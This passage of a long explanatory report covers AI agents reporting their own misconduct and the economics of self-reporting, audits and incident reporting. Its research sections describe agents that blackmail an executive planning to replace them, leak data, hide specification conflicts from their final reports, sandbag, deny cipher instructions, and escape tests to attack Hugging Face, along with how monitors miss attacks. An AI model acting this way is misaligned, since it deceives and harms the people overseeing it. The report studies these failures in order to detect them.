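The agents still misbehaved, so the fall came mainly from their reporting it. If the models succeeded as often as before, GPT-4.1 must have reported about nine in ten of its successful attacks, and GPT-4.1 mini fewer than six in ten. The trained agents made almost no false reports when doing honest work.

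An alternative is to train the agent to ignore malicious instructions, but this can also make it ignore harmless ones. When the researchers tried it, GPT-4.1's compliance with harmless instructions of a similar form fell from 97% to 4%.

Another option is to have a second AI system watch the agent. Lee and colleagues compared the reporting tool with a monitor as capable as GPT-4.1, set to flag 5% of honest work by mistake. The monitor missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported themselves. Self-reports worked better when each step looked normal, but the monitor did as well or better when a single action was plainly suspicious. When the researchers searched for instructions that would defeat each defence, neither was fully robust, and using both gave the lowest rates of undetected attacks. An operator whose agents had learned to report themselves would therefore still lose protection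 by dropping its monitor.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

Researchers can call a false statement a lie only if they have some evidence of what the model knew. Li and colleagues mention the Replit case as an example of a model lying about what it had done, but in the exchange that Tom's Hardware describes, the agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked. Its false statement about the rollback could have been a lie, a guess or a sincere mistake. Replit's documentation had the right answer, but nobody has shown that the agent had read it.

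Wang and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They look for evidence of that belief in the model's other behaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered a multiple-choice question correctly when the user asked neutrally, but wrongly when the user hinted at a harmful purpose. Since only the apparent purpose had changed, the model probably still knew the answer. In another, the researchers trained a model to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing of any such instructions. Its obedience showed that it could read the instructions.

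The evidence was weaker for a model that the researchers had trained to solve maths problems well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the model might have been pretending to fail, or it might have been unable to find the answer. The researchers had it write the user's next message to see whether this imaginary user would object to the solution. The user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions but also to 40% of the correct ones, so an objection had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9, which is modest evidence that the model recognised its own error. General honesty training provided better evidence, because it improved the model's answers without teaching any mathematics.

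When simply asked whether their earlier statements were true, the models scored an average of 0.82 at separating their own lies from their honest statements, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best technique raised this average only to 0.88. A model may thus lie in one context and identify the lie in another, though the researchers had not trained these models to defend their lies when questioned.

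Honesty training also depends on what the model believes. Li and colleagues repeated their training with questions so hard that GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Most of the improvement disappeared when the examples taught the model to call those answers false, as they were, but much of it returned when the examples taught the model to call them true, as it apparently believed. The model learned to be candid by reporting its own view, even when that view was wrong. A developer that trained a model to agree with the developer's records could therefore get less honest reports.

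### Faults that nobody asked about

Training a model to admit one kind of fault can lead it to admit others. After GPT-4.1 learned to admit wrong answers to school questions, it also admitted secret objectives. The reporting agents learned from cases in which someone had told them to misbehave, and Lee and colleagues then tested them in a simulated company where nobody told them to. An agent managing an email inbox discovered that an executive wanted to replace it, and it had opportunities to blackmail him or leak confidential information. The trained agents often reported their own misbehavior here too, and more training examples improved the results.

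In all these experiments, however, the researchers knew what the fault was, because they had planted it or built a situation to provoke it. A fault they had not imagined would not have appeared in the scores. Barak and colleagues accept that this limits confessions, since a model might answer honestly about everything on its list and never mention a problem outside it. A general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" might help, but Li and colleagues found that models gave more denials and refusals when asked open-ended questions than when given a fixed choice between two statements.

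A model may be unable to report some of its faults because it doesn't represent them in a form it can put into words. It could learn from thousands of rewarded examples to favour one supplier without ever forming the thought that it does so. Li and colleagues note that their method requires a model that can state its objective, and that goals acquired in training may behave differently from goals written in an instruction. Even an honest model would deny a bias it could not detect, just as the models in the previous section could not predict how often they would misbehave. Comparing the model's choices across many cases would reveal such a bias, whatever the model reported.

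Pressing models harder for admissions could also produce more false ones, and some models, like Llama-3.3-70B in *Did you lie?*, already admit to faults too readily. The confession, self-report and reporting-tool experiments mostly used models from 2025, so the error rates they found may not hold for current models.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can read it as a kind of self-report that the model did not write for its user. In some cases in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, models recognised a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the final report or implied there that the code met the specification. An investigator who had only the final reports would have missed these cases.

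A model's reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, then checking whether it affects the answer and whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely mention hints that influenced them, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026). *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

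If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a helpful hint, that is almost no evidence that the model didn't use it. If a model mentions such hints 2% of the time when it uses them and never otherwise, a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that it had used one should still put the chance at about 50% after finding no mention. An explicit statement in the reasoning that the model is about to cheat is much more informative, because the model has little to gain by inventing it.

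Barak and colleagues compared how well a monitor performs when it reads a model's confession and when it reads the model's written reasoning. On tests of whether a hint or bias had affected an answer, the monitor often did worse with the confession, though in some cases the confession helped. They point out that these tests are a poor fit for confessions, because being influenced by a hint is not necessarily a violation. Confessions also worked for a model that wrote no reasoning, which could matter if future models reason in ways that people can't read.

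Measurements of a model's internal activity can reveal influences that its written reasoning omits. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* describes a 2026 experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to detect whether a model would use a hint. The classifiers did as well as an AI monitor that read all of the model's reasoning, even when they were applied before the reasoning began, and they did better than the monitor when applied after it ended. The information was therefore present inside the model even when its text didn't reliably reveal it, but only someone with access to the model's internals could run this check.

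## Penalties, immunity and the decision to report

A model in OpenAI's confession training keeps whatever reward its cheating earned, so admitting a fault carries no penalty. A company that reports its own breach of a safety rule usually does face a penalty, but it may still report the breach if it would be worse off staying silent.

### A smaller fine for coming forward

Suppose a regulator fines companies $1 million for a certain breach and catches one in ten of those that commit it. A company that keeps quiet has a 10% chance of paying $1 million, so its expected fine is $100,000. If the regulator fines companies that report themselves only $99,000, reporting is cheaper on average.

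Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that such a discount hardly weakens deterrence. Without the discount, a company that cares only about money breaks the rule if it would gain more than $100,000. The discount lowers that threshold to $99,000, so it changes the behavior only of companies whose gain lies between the two figures.

The regulator also saves effort. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have broken the rule. Without the discount, the regulator inspects 100 companies, finds about 20 offenders and collects about $20 million. With the discount, all 200 offenders report themselves and pay $19.8 million in total, and the regulator inspects 80 of the remaining 800 companies. Those inspections should find nothing, but the regulator has to keep doing them, because offenders come forward only while they fear an inspection.

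The right discount depends on how good the inspections are. If inspectors miss a fifth of the breaches at the companies they inspect, the chance of detection falls to 8%, and the fine for a company that reports itself has to fall below $80,000. A company that dislikes risk would accept a somewhat larger fine in return for certainty.

Kaplow and Shavell argue that the less evidence the police have when someone confesses, the larger the reduction in penalty should be. By that reasoning, OpenAI, which took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack after the victim had gone to the police, would deserve less credit than a developer that reported an attack nobody had noticed.

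Many offenders never report themselves, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons. The discount may be too small, or an offender may underestimate the risk of getting caught or not know that it broke a rule. Some offenders also know that they are unusually hard to catch. A company with a 2% chance of getting caught and fined $1 million has an expected cost of $20,000, so it won't report itself and pay $99,000. A single discount therefore attracts mainly the offenders that inspectors were most likely to find.

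### When lawsuits follow the report

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, one authority imposes one penalty, but a breach may also have victims who can sue. Suppose the victims will win $400,000 if the breach becomes known, whether the company reports it or the regulator finds it.

| | Company reports | Company stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | About $100,000 | 10% of $1 million = $100,000 |
| Lawsuits | $400,000 | 10% of $400,000 = $40,000 |
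| Expected total | About $500,000 | $140,000 |

Reporting now costs $500,000, more than three times the expected cost of staying silent. Getting caught costs $1.4 million in all, so reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of detection exceeded about 36% ($500,000 divided by $1.4 million).

A bigger discount on the fine can't solve the problem. If the regulator waived the fine completely, a company that reported would still lose $400,000 to lawsuits, so reporting would be worthwhile only if the chance of detection were at least about 29%. At a 10% chance, the regulator would have to pay the company $260,000 to report. It could instead raise the fine for a concealed breach to $4.6 million, but that is far above the maximum under a law such as SB 53.

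Another solution is for the regulator to keep the report confidential from people who might sue. If victims still discover the breach 10% of the time, reporting costs the company a $100,000 fine plus an expected $40,000 in compensation. That equals the cost of silence, so a slightly smaller fine would make reporting cheaper. Victims lose nothing if the company would otherwise have stayed silent, but they lose most of their compensation if it would have gone public anyway.

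### What silence reveals

Companies also have good news to report, and failing to report any can be strong evidence against them. Suppose pharmacies are choosing among AI agents and know that every developer has measured its agent's dosing accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores are spread evenly, and the law punishes false figures, so each developer publishes its true score or nothing. If pharmacies assume that silent developers have an average score of 50, every developer with more than 50 gains by publishing. The developers still silent then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only developers with a score of 0 have no reason to publish.

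The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate papers in 1981. It holds only if readers know that the company has the facts. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some companies have no information and can't prove it, companies with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

A simpler version of the pharmacy example shows how fast the inference from silence weakens when some developers never run the tests. Suppose 20% of agents are dangerous, and developers publish their test results only if the agent is safe. If every developer ran the tests, every silent developer's agent is dangerous. If 10% of developers never ran them, a silent developer's agent has a 71% chance of being dangerous. If half never ran them, the chance is 33%.

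Silence is also weaker evidence of a bad score if publishing has drawbacks. A developer with a good score might withhold it to protect a trade secret, or because it expects a patient's lawyer to quote the few errors the tests found.

A regulator that can't compel developers to publish test results could still require them to state whether they ran a particular test, which would make their silence about the results more informative. Without that rule, a developer that expects a bad result can skip the test and truthfully say it knows of no problem.

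### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan argues in the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that lawsuits strengthen this temptation. Tort law makes people and companies compensate those they wrongfully injure. A company's own tests can help an injured person prove that the product caused the harm. They can also show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

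Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pharmacy agent has a 20% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would do $10 million of harm to patients, and that the developer could repair it for $2 million. If the developer never looks for the flaw, patients can prove what injured them only 10% of the time, so the developer's expected damages are $200,000. If it looks and finds the flaw, it has to make the repair, because its own records would make the patients' case easy to prove. The expected cost of the repair is $400,000. Not looking therefore saves the developer $200,000 on average and exposes patients to an expected $2 million of harm.

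Ramakrishnan considers the problem worse for AI than for most dangerous products. Makers of cars and chemicals also face regulators who can demand tests and reports, but AI developers face little regulation of this kind. Some of the most serious risks are poorly understood, and the developers have most of the expertise needed to study them.

Stricter liability would not necessarily help. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so proof that its product caused the harm is more damaging to it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model. Victims of a cyberattack would struggle to show that the attackers used a downloaded model, but if the developer ran the model on its own servers, its logs might prove it. A developer that fears such evidence therefore has a reason to allow downloads, even though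 this is the riskier form of release. Under a negligence rule, it would at least have to worry about looking careless.

Testing can help a company defend itself in court as well as expose it to liability. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, has sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. A developer with no test records could not make that defence. But the defence works only if the model passed, so it encourages developers to run the tests they expect to pass.

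Lawsuits also bring out information. People who sue for negligence have to show what the company did wrong, which gives them a reason to investigate its decisions. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Ramakrishnan accepts that such investigations have probably exposed dangerous products in other industries. But these investigations usually begin after someone has been hurt, so they can't replace the tests that a developer skipped before release.

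Courts could also increase developers' liability for not testing. A patient who blames the developer for not testing has to link that failure to the injury, but Ramakrishnan points out that judges often relax this requirement when a company's carelessness made that kind of accident more likely. In the invented example, the developer would have a reason to test if patients' chance of winning rose from 10% to more than 20%.

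SB 53 has weakened the claim that developers face no regulatory pressure, at least over catastrophic risks. Ramakrishnan's argument also predicts behaviour from incentives and past litigation over toxic substances, and doesn't measure how many tests AI developers have skipped because of lawsuits.

Ramakrishnan wants to keep negligence liability and suggests that legislators add extra damages for a developer that injured someone and either had not disclosed the incident or had not taken reasonable steps to discover it. These damages might need to be very large. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of detection, the victims of a concealed breach would have to win $4 million instead of $400,000 for reporting to cost no more than concealment. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate risks and let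 independent parties check that they do.

### Immunity for pilots

Aviation encourages reports by protecting reporters from most of the negative consequences of reporting. NASA (2021) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and says the crash of TWA Flight 514 prompted the system's link to research on human error.

The system protects reporters in two ways. The FAA may not use a report in an enforcement action unless it concerns an accident or a crime, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. Filing a report can also spare a pilot a fine or a suspended licence if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. The FAA treats the report as evidence of a "constructive attitude", as FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, its guidance for drone operators, puts it. NASA (2021) lists the conditions:

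- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacked the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of aviation law in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

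The FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rules. As the third condition is worded, the pilot would then apparently lose this protection for the next five years.

A pilot who mishears an instruction and climbs above her assigned altitude can report the mistake to NASA. NASA removes her name from the report, and the FAA can't use it against her. If a radar recording leads the FAA to her anyway, she avoids the penalty. She is better off reporting, no matter how unlikely it is that anyone noticed.

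A regulator that waived penalties for every offender who reported would lose much of its power to deter. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company that paid nothing after reporting would break the rule whenever it stood to gain. Aviation regulators reduce this problem by excluding deliberate violations. The threat of a fine probably does less to prevent honest mistakes, so waiving fines for them sacrifices little deterrence.

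A pilot may not realise that some reports are excluded from confidentiality. According to the FAA's circular on the programme, NASA screens each report, refers evidence of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and also passes on reports of accidents. NASA warns that it forwards these reports with the reporter's identity attached.

Immunity also affects which events appear in the database. Pilots gain most from reporting a mistake when they think a controller saw it, so the system probably receives more reports of mistakes that others noticed. Suppose one airport has good radar and 100 altitude errors a year, of which pilots report 60. Another has poor radar and 200 errors, of which pilots report 40. The second airport would appear safer despite having twice as many errors. The database would show even fewer errors at both, since fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter it, according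 to the FAA. These reports are most useful for revealing hazards, such as two runways that pilots keep confusing. Investigators can then measure those hazards by other means.

### Do companies that report go on to behave better?

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties under its Audit Policy for facilities that find a violation through their own monitoring, disclose it promptly, correct it and take steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm. Facilities must also disclose the violation before regulators would probably have found it themselves, a condition broadly consistent with Kaplow and Shavell's argument about timing.

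Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether facilities that used the policy did better afterwards. They matched 688 of these facilities with about 19,300 others that had not reported themselves but were in the same industries and had the same recent record of inspections, violations and enforcement. They compared how often regulators inspected each group and, among facilities that had to report toxic releases, the number of accidental releases.

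| Facilities that reported themselves, compared with similar ones that did not | Accidental toxic releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| With a clean recent record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| With recent violations | No clear change | No clear change |

A self-report was therefore a good sign mainly when it came from a company with a clean record. Regulators seem to have understood this, since they relaxed inspections only for those companies. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011), a later version of the study, likewise concluded that companies that reported violations improved their performance and deserved the lighter scrutiny.

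The study doesn't prove that reporting caused the improvement, because companies chose whether to come forward and those that did may already have been planning to improve. The figures for toxic releases are also self-reports, which the facilities had to submit to the EPA. Closer internal monitoring should have uncovered more releases, which makes the recorded fall more convincing, but a company that wanted to keep the regulator's goodwill might have under-reported them.

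*Big field, small potatoes*, an assessment of the policy's record, found that the typical violation companies reported was relatively minor, and that the reported violations concerned paperwork more often, and pollution less often, than the ones the EPA found itself. The exclusion for serious harm explains some of this. Companies may also have been less willing to report serious breaches because, as in the example with lawsuits, these bring costs that the EPA can't waive.

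Research that Toffel and Short cite also found that facilities were more likely to report themselves after regulators had paid them closer attention. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which a higher chance of detection makes reporting more attractive. Short later found that watching companies is more effective than warning them, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*.

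### Options for AI incident reporting

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that a single system rarely works well for both punishing companies and learning from their mistakes, because fear of punishment discourages reports. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two purposes.

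One system could require AI developers to report serious harm to a regulator, and another could collect voluntary reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. California's SB 53 is similar to the first. The second might have received an early report of the escapes that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which fell below the state's threshold. Wei and Heim call aviation's programme the gold standard for voluntary reporting, partly because NASA, which runs it, does not regulate airlines. An AI equivalent would need a host that understands the technology and has no power to fine anyone.

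Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. A report about a misheard altitude could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and the details of an incident might identify one of them. Removing those details would protect the developer but make the report less useful to others. In a confidential system, staff would know who reported but not reveal it, so they could at least ask the reporter questions before deciding what to publish.

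Developers might also report in order to learn from one another. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers that contribute safety information should receive what others contribute. This would give a developer a reason to take part even if it has no fine to avoid. But a developer could contribute trivial incidents and keep quiet about serious ones, much as companies mostly reported minor violations to the EPA, so the organisers would need to set a minimum standard for contributions.

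A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), the NTIA, a US agency that advises on technology policy, reported that some commenters doubted whether AI companies should get one for harm their systems cause. Several commenters supported protecting researchers who test AI systems in good faith. The NTIA also raised the possibility of a safe harbour for companies that share safety information with each other.

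A safe harbour's effect on victims depends on what it covers. A rule that barred people from suing a developer after it reported an incident would leave them without compensation and weaken the developer's reason to prevent the harm. A narrower rule could bar them from using the report in court but let them sue on other evidence, as the FAA can act on a radar recording but not on a pilot's report. In the example with lawsuits, reporting would then cost the developer about as much as staying silent, provided that the report did not lead victims to evidence they would otherwise have missed. Lawmakers could deny the protection to developers that acted deliberately or injured someone, as aviation rules do.

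Whistleblowers make it riskier for a developer to stay silent. SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An engineer who noticed ordinary dosing errors in a pharmacy agent would have to rely on general employment law for protection.

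Even a modest chance that an employee will speak up can make reporting the cheaper choice for a company. In the example with lawsuits, the regulator had a 10% chance of detecting the breach. If an employee independently had a 30% chance of revealing it, the combined chance would be 37%, just above the 36% at which reporting becomes cheaper. Audits could raise the chance further. Managers who fear leaks might tell fewer people about problems or order fewer tests. But an employee can also reveal that the company decided not to run a test, which makes it harder for the company to claim that it simply had nothing to report.

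## Audits and outside records

Whether a company gains by reporting a breach depends largely on the chance that someone else will find it. Audits and outside records raise that chance. Field studies of taxpayers, power stations and factories show that checking can make reports much more accurate, but it helps far less when the inspected company controls the measuring instrument or chooses the inspector.

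### Income that somebody else reports

Employers report their workers' wages to the tax authority, so a worker who understates hers contradicts a record she doesn't control. A self-employed decorator, though, may be the only person who tells the authority what he earned.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties also reported, because they were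 already declaring nearly all of it.

The outside record accounts for only part of the gap. Business income is harder to calculate than wages, so some of the errors were probably honest. But auditors find only evasion that leaves traces, and an unrecorded cash payment may leave none, so the true gap could be even larger.

An outside record is also reliable only if the third party who supplies it has no reason to join in the lie. An employer can usually deduct wages from its taxable profit, so it would pay more tax if it understated them. A customer who pays a decorator in cash for a discount has no such reason to report the payment.

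A few third parties hold records that can help check what AI developers report. A cloud provider's bills show how much computing power a developer rented, and a victim's logs can show an attack, as Hugging Face's did. But cloud bills don't show which tests the developer ran, and a developer that owns its data centres doesn't get them.

### Pollution readings and a satellite

China's larger polluters measure their own emissions automatically. From the end of 2013, the government required 14,410 firms to upload hourly readings to public websites. On 1 July 2014, the sulphur dioxide limit for coal power plants fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas to 200 in most places and to 50 in "key regions", which were heavily polluted and densely populated.

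Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the plants' readings with NASA satellite measurements. The satellite can't separate neighbouring chimneys, so the main comparison used 35 plants that each accounted for at least half of the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres. The percentages below are converted from the study's logarithmic estimates.

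| | New limit | Fall in the plants' own readings | Fall in the satellite's readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key regions | 50 | 40% | None |
| Other regions | 200 | 28% | 19% |

The satellite picks up sulphur dioxide from every source in the area, so it should show a smaller fall than the plants report. If its readings had tracked the plants' figures as closely in the key regions as they did elsewhere, they would have fallen by about 28% there. They showed no change, and the margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 18%. This evidence is weak because the figures for the key regions cover only about seven plants.

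Karplus and colleagues checked whether emissions from neighbouring power plants, winter heating or other factories could explain the mismatch, and found that they did not. But the plants may not have falsified their readings. They could have moved production to dirtier boilers that had no monitors, which would make the public record misleading even if every reading was accurate.

Two other facts make falsification plausible. In the key regions, plants' reported compliance improved substantially after data gaps averaging 19 days. The penalty for falsifying data had also been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, so a plant over the limit could be better off lying, even if caught. The plants did not hide everything, since their own readings put them within the new limit only about half the time.

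The plants' readings were therefore least trustworthy where the limit was hardest to meet. AI developers face similar pressure when a test result decides whether they can release a model, so results just below a danger threshold deserve more checking than results far below it. Truck drivers' electronic logs also showed that an automatic instrument isn't enough if its owner can alter the data or choose what it measures.

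### Auditors whom the polluters chose and paid

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors since 1996. An auditor visits a plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator certified the auditors, limited how many plants each team could audit, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could withdraw certification for false reports.

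But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Before the experiment described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Taking the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

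The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system:

- The researchers, not the plant, assigned the auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

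Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made unannounced measurements at plants still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit. The colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Daily variation in pollution would explain some disagreement, but not so many readings just below the limit.

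Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%. The table shows that this made a report of compliance much more informative, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 56% | 62% |
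| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a report of compliance was true | 66% | 92% |
| Likelihood ratio of a report of compliance | 1.5 | 7 |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution when the plant was not choosing and paying them, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

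About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, a better-paid auditor could still sell a clean report, and even with checks, an auditor that needs the plant to hire it again gains from a reputation for leniency. False reporting continued under the new system, since 39% of its particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

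### How many reports to check

Suppose the pharmacy agent has filled 10,000 orders and noted on each one that it checked the dose. The pharmacy can compare a random sample of the notes with the agent's logs. If 5% of the notes are false, a sample of 59 will include at least one false note about 95% of the time, because the chance that all 59 are true is 0.95^59, or about 5%.

The number of checks needed depends on how common false notes are:

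| Share of notes that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing three by the share of false notes gives the approximate number of checks needed. The total number of notes hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 59 checks would work about as well for a million orders as for 10,000.

If all 59 notes turn out to be true, the pharmacy can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all the notes are false, but not that none are. Checking 59 is enough only if the checker always recognises a false note. If the checker misses half of them, the pharmacy needs to check 119.

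Sampling is good at detecting habitual misreporting but can easily miss a single concealed event. If a developer has written 1,000 incident reports and falsified only the one about its worst incident, an auditor who checks 59 at random has a 5.9% chance of finding it. Auditors can improve their odds by examining the most serious incidents first, but sampling existing reports won't reveal an incident that nobody recorded.

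Checks can also deter false reports even if most reports go unchecked. If an auditor falsified ten readings under Gujarat's 20% rule, the colleges had about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of them, assuming they picked readings independently.

### Four levels of AI audit

An AI developer's safety claims are hard to check because much of the evidence is inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much an audit can prove.

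| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Use of several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Testers found no sign that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Hidden systems, differences between policy and practice, deliberate concealment |
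| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing use and past incidents, interviews with staff | The developer's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The internals of every model, continuous monitoring, the right to examine any decision | The developer has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
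| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, physical tests of computer chips | The developer is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, auditors mostly believe what the company tells them. At level 2, they check directly but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. These levels are therefore best at finding mistaken or incomplete reports, and a company determined to deceive auditors might pass both. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only with large investments.

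An audit can also describe accurately what it examined but give a wrong picture of the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the auditors might test the pharmacy developer's standard agent while a hospital chain uses a version with a filter switched off, or the developer might add a new tool to the agent the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, state the conditions under which their findings hold, and withdraw the findings when those conditions change.

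The Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's internal tests with some safeguards switched off, so an audit of the company's released products could have found nothing wrong. Level 2 auditors would ask about past incidents and might have heard about the agent that reached the internet in late May. But only one team knew about it, so the auditors would have had to interview that team or find a record of what it saw.

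Developers may refuse access to some material for good reasons, such as security or privacy. If a developer refuses without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. A developer would then gain less by withholding a bad record. This would make silence more informative, as in the disclosure models of the previous section.

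Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work or influence if audits became common. This is a reason to be cautious about their case for more auditing, but not about their account of what each level would miss, because that account makes audits look weaker.

### Laws on outside assessors

Illinois and California both passed laws on outside assessment in 2026. Illinois's SB 315 was the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

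California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) still described it as a bill about a state commission on AI standards and safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

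These bills determine who may assess AI systems and how, but they do not force developers to submit to an assessment. California published recommendations on 18 November that would go further. According to Random Lengths News, a group of experts Newsom convened proposed that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, the state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI systems to design their successors.

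The recommendations are not yet law. If legislators adopted the testing requirement, it would cover development, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. The group also proposed wider incident reporting, which could cover events below the current threshold, including the Hugging Face attack.

California's approach is called "trust but verify". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, recommended combining information published by developers with independent checks, and protecting outside evaluators from legal risk. SB 53 covers the publication part by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and test summaries. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

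Gujarat's experience suggests that a register of approved auditors won't be enough. Auditors there needed certification and could lose it, yet they routinely filed false reports. AB 1405's independence standards will matter most if they affect how developers choose and pay their auditors, and if someone repeats a sample of the auditors' work.

### Who would pay the assessors

The simplest arrangement is for each developer to hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did and as companies usually do for financial audits. Brundage and colleagues accept this at the lower levels, with safeguards such as disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people moving between auditing and the industry. At level 3, they require the audit's funding to come from a source other than the audited company. They also propose a body that would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation,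 a role similar to that of Gujarat's colleges.

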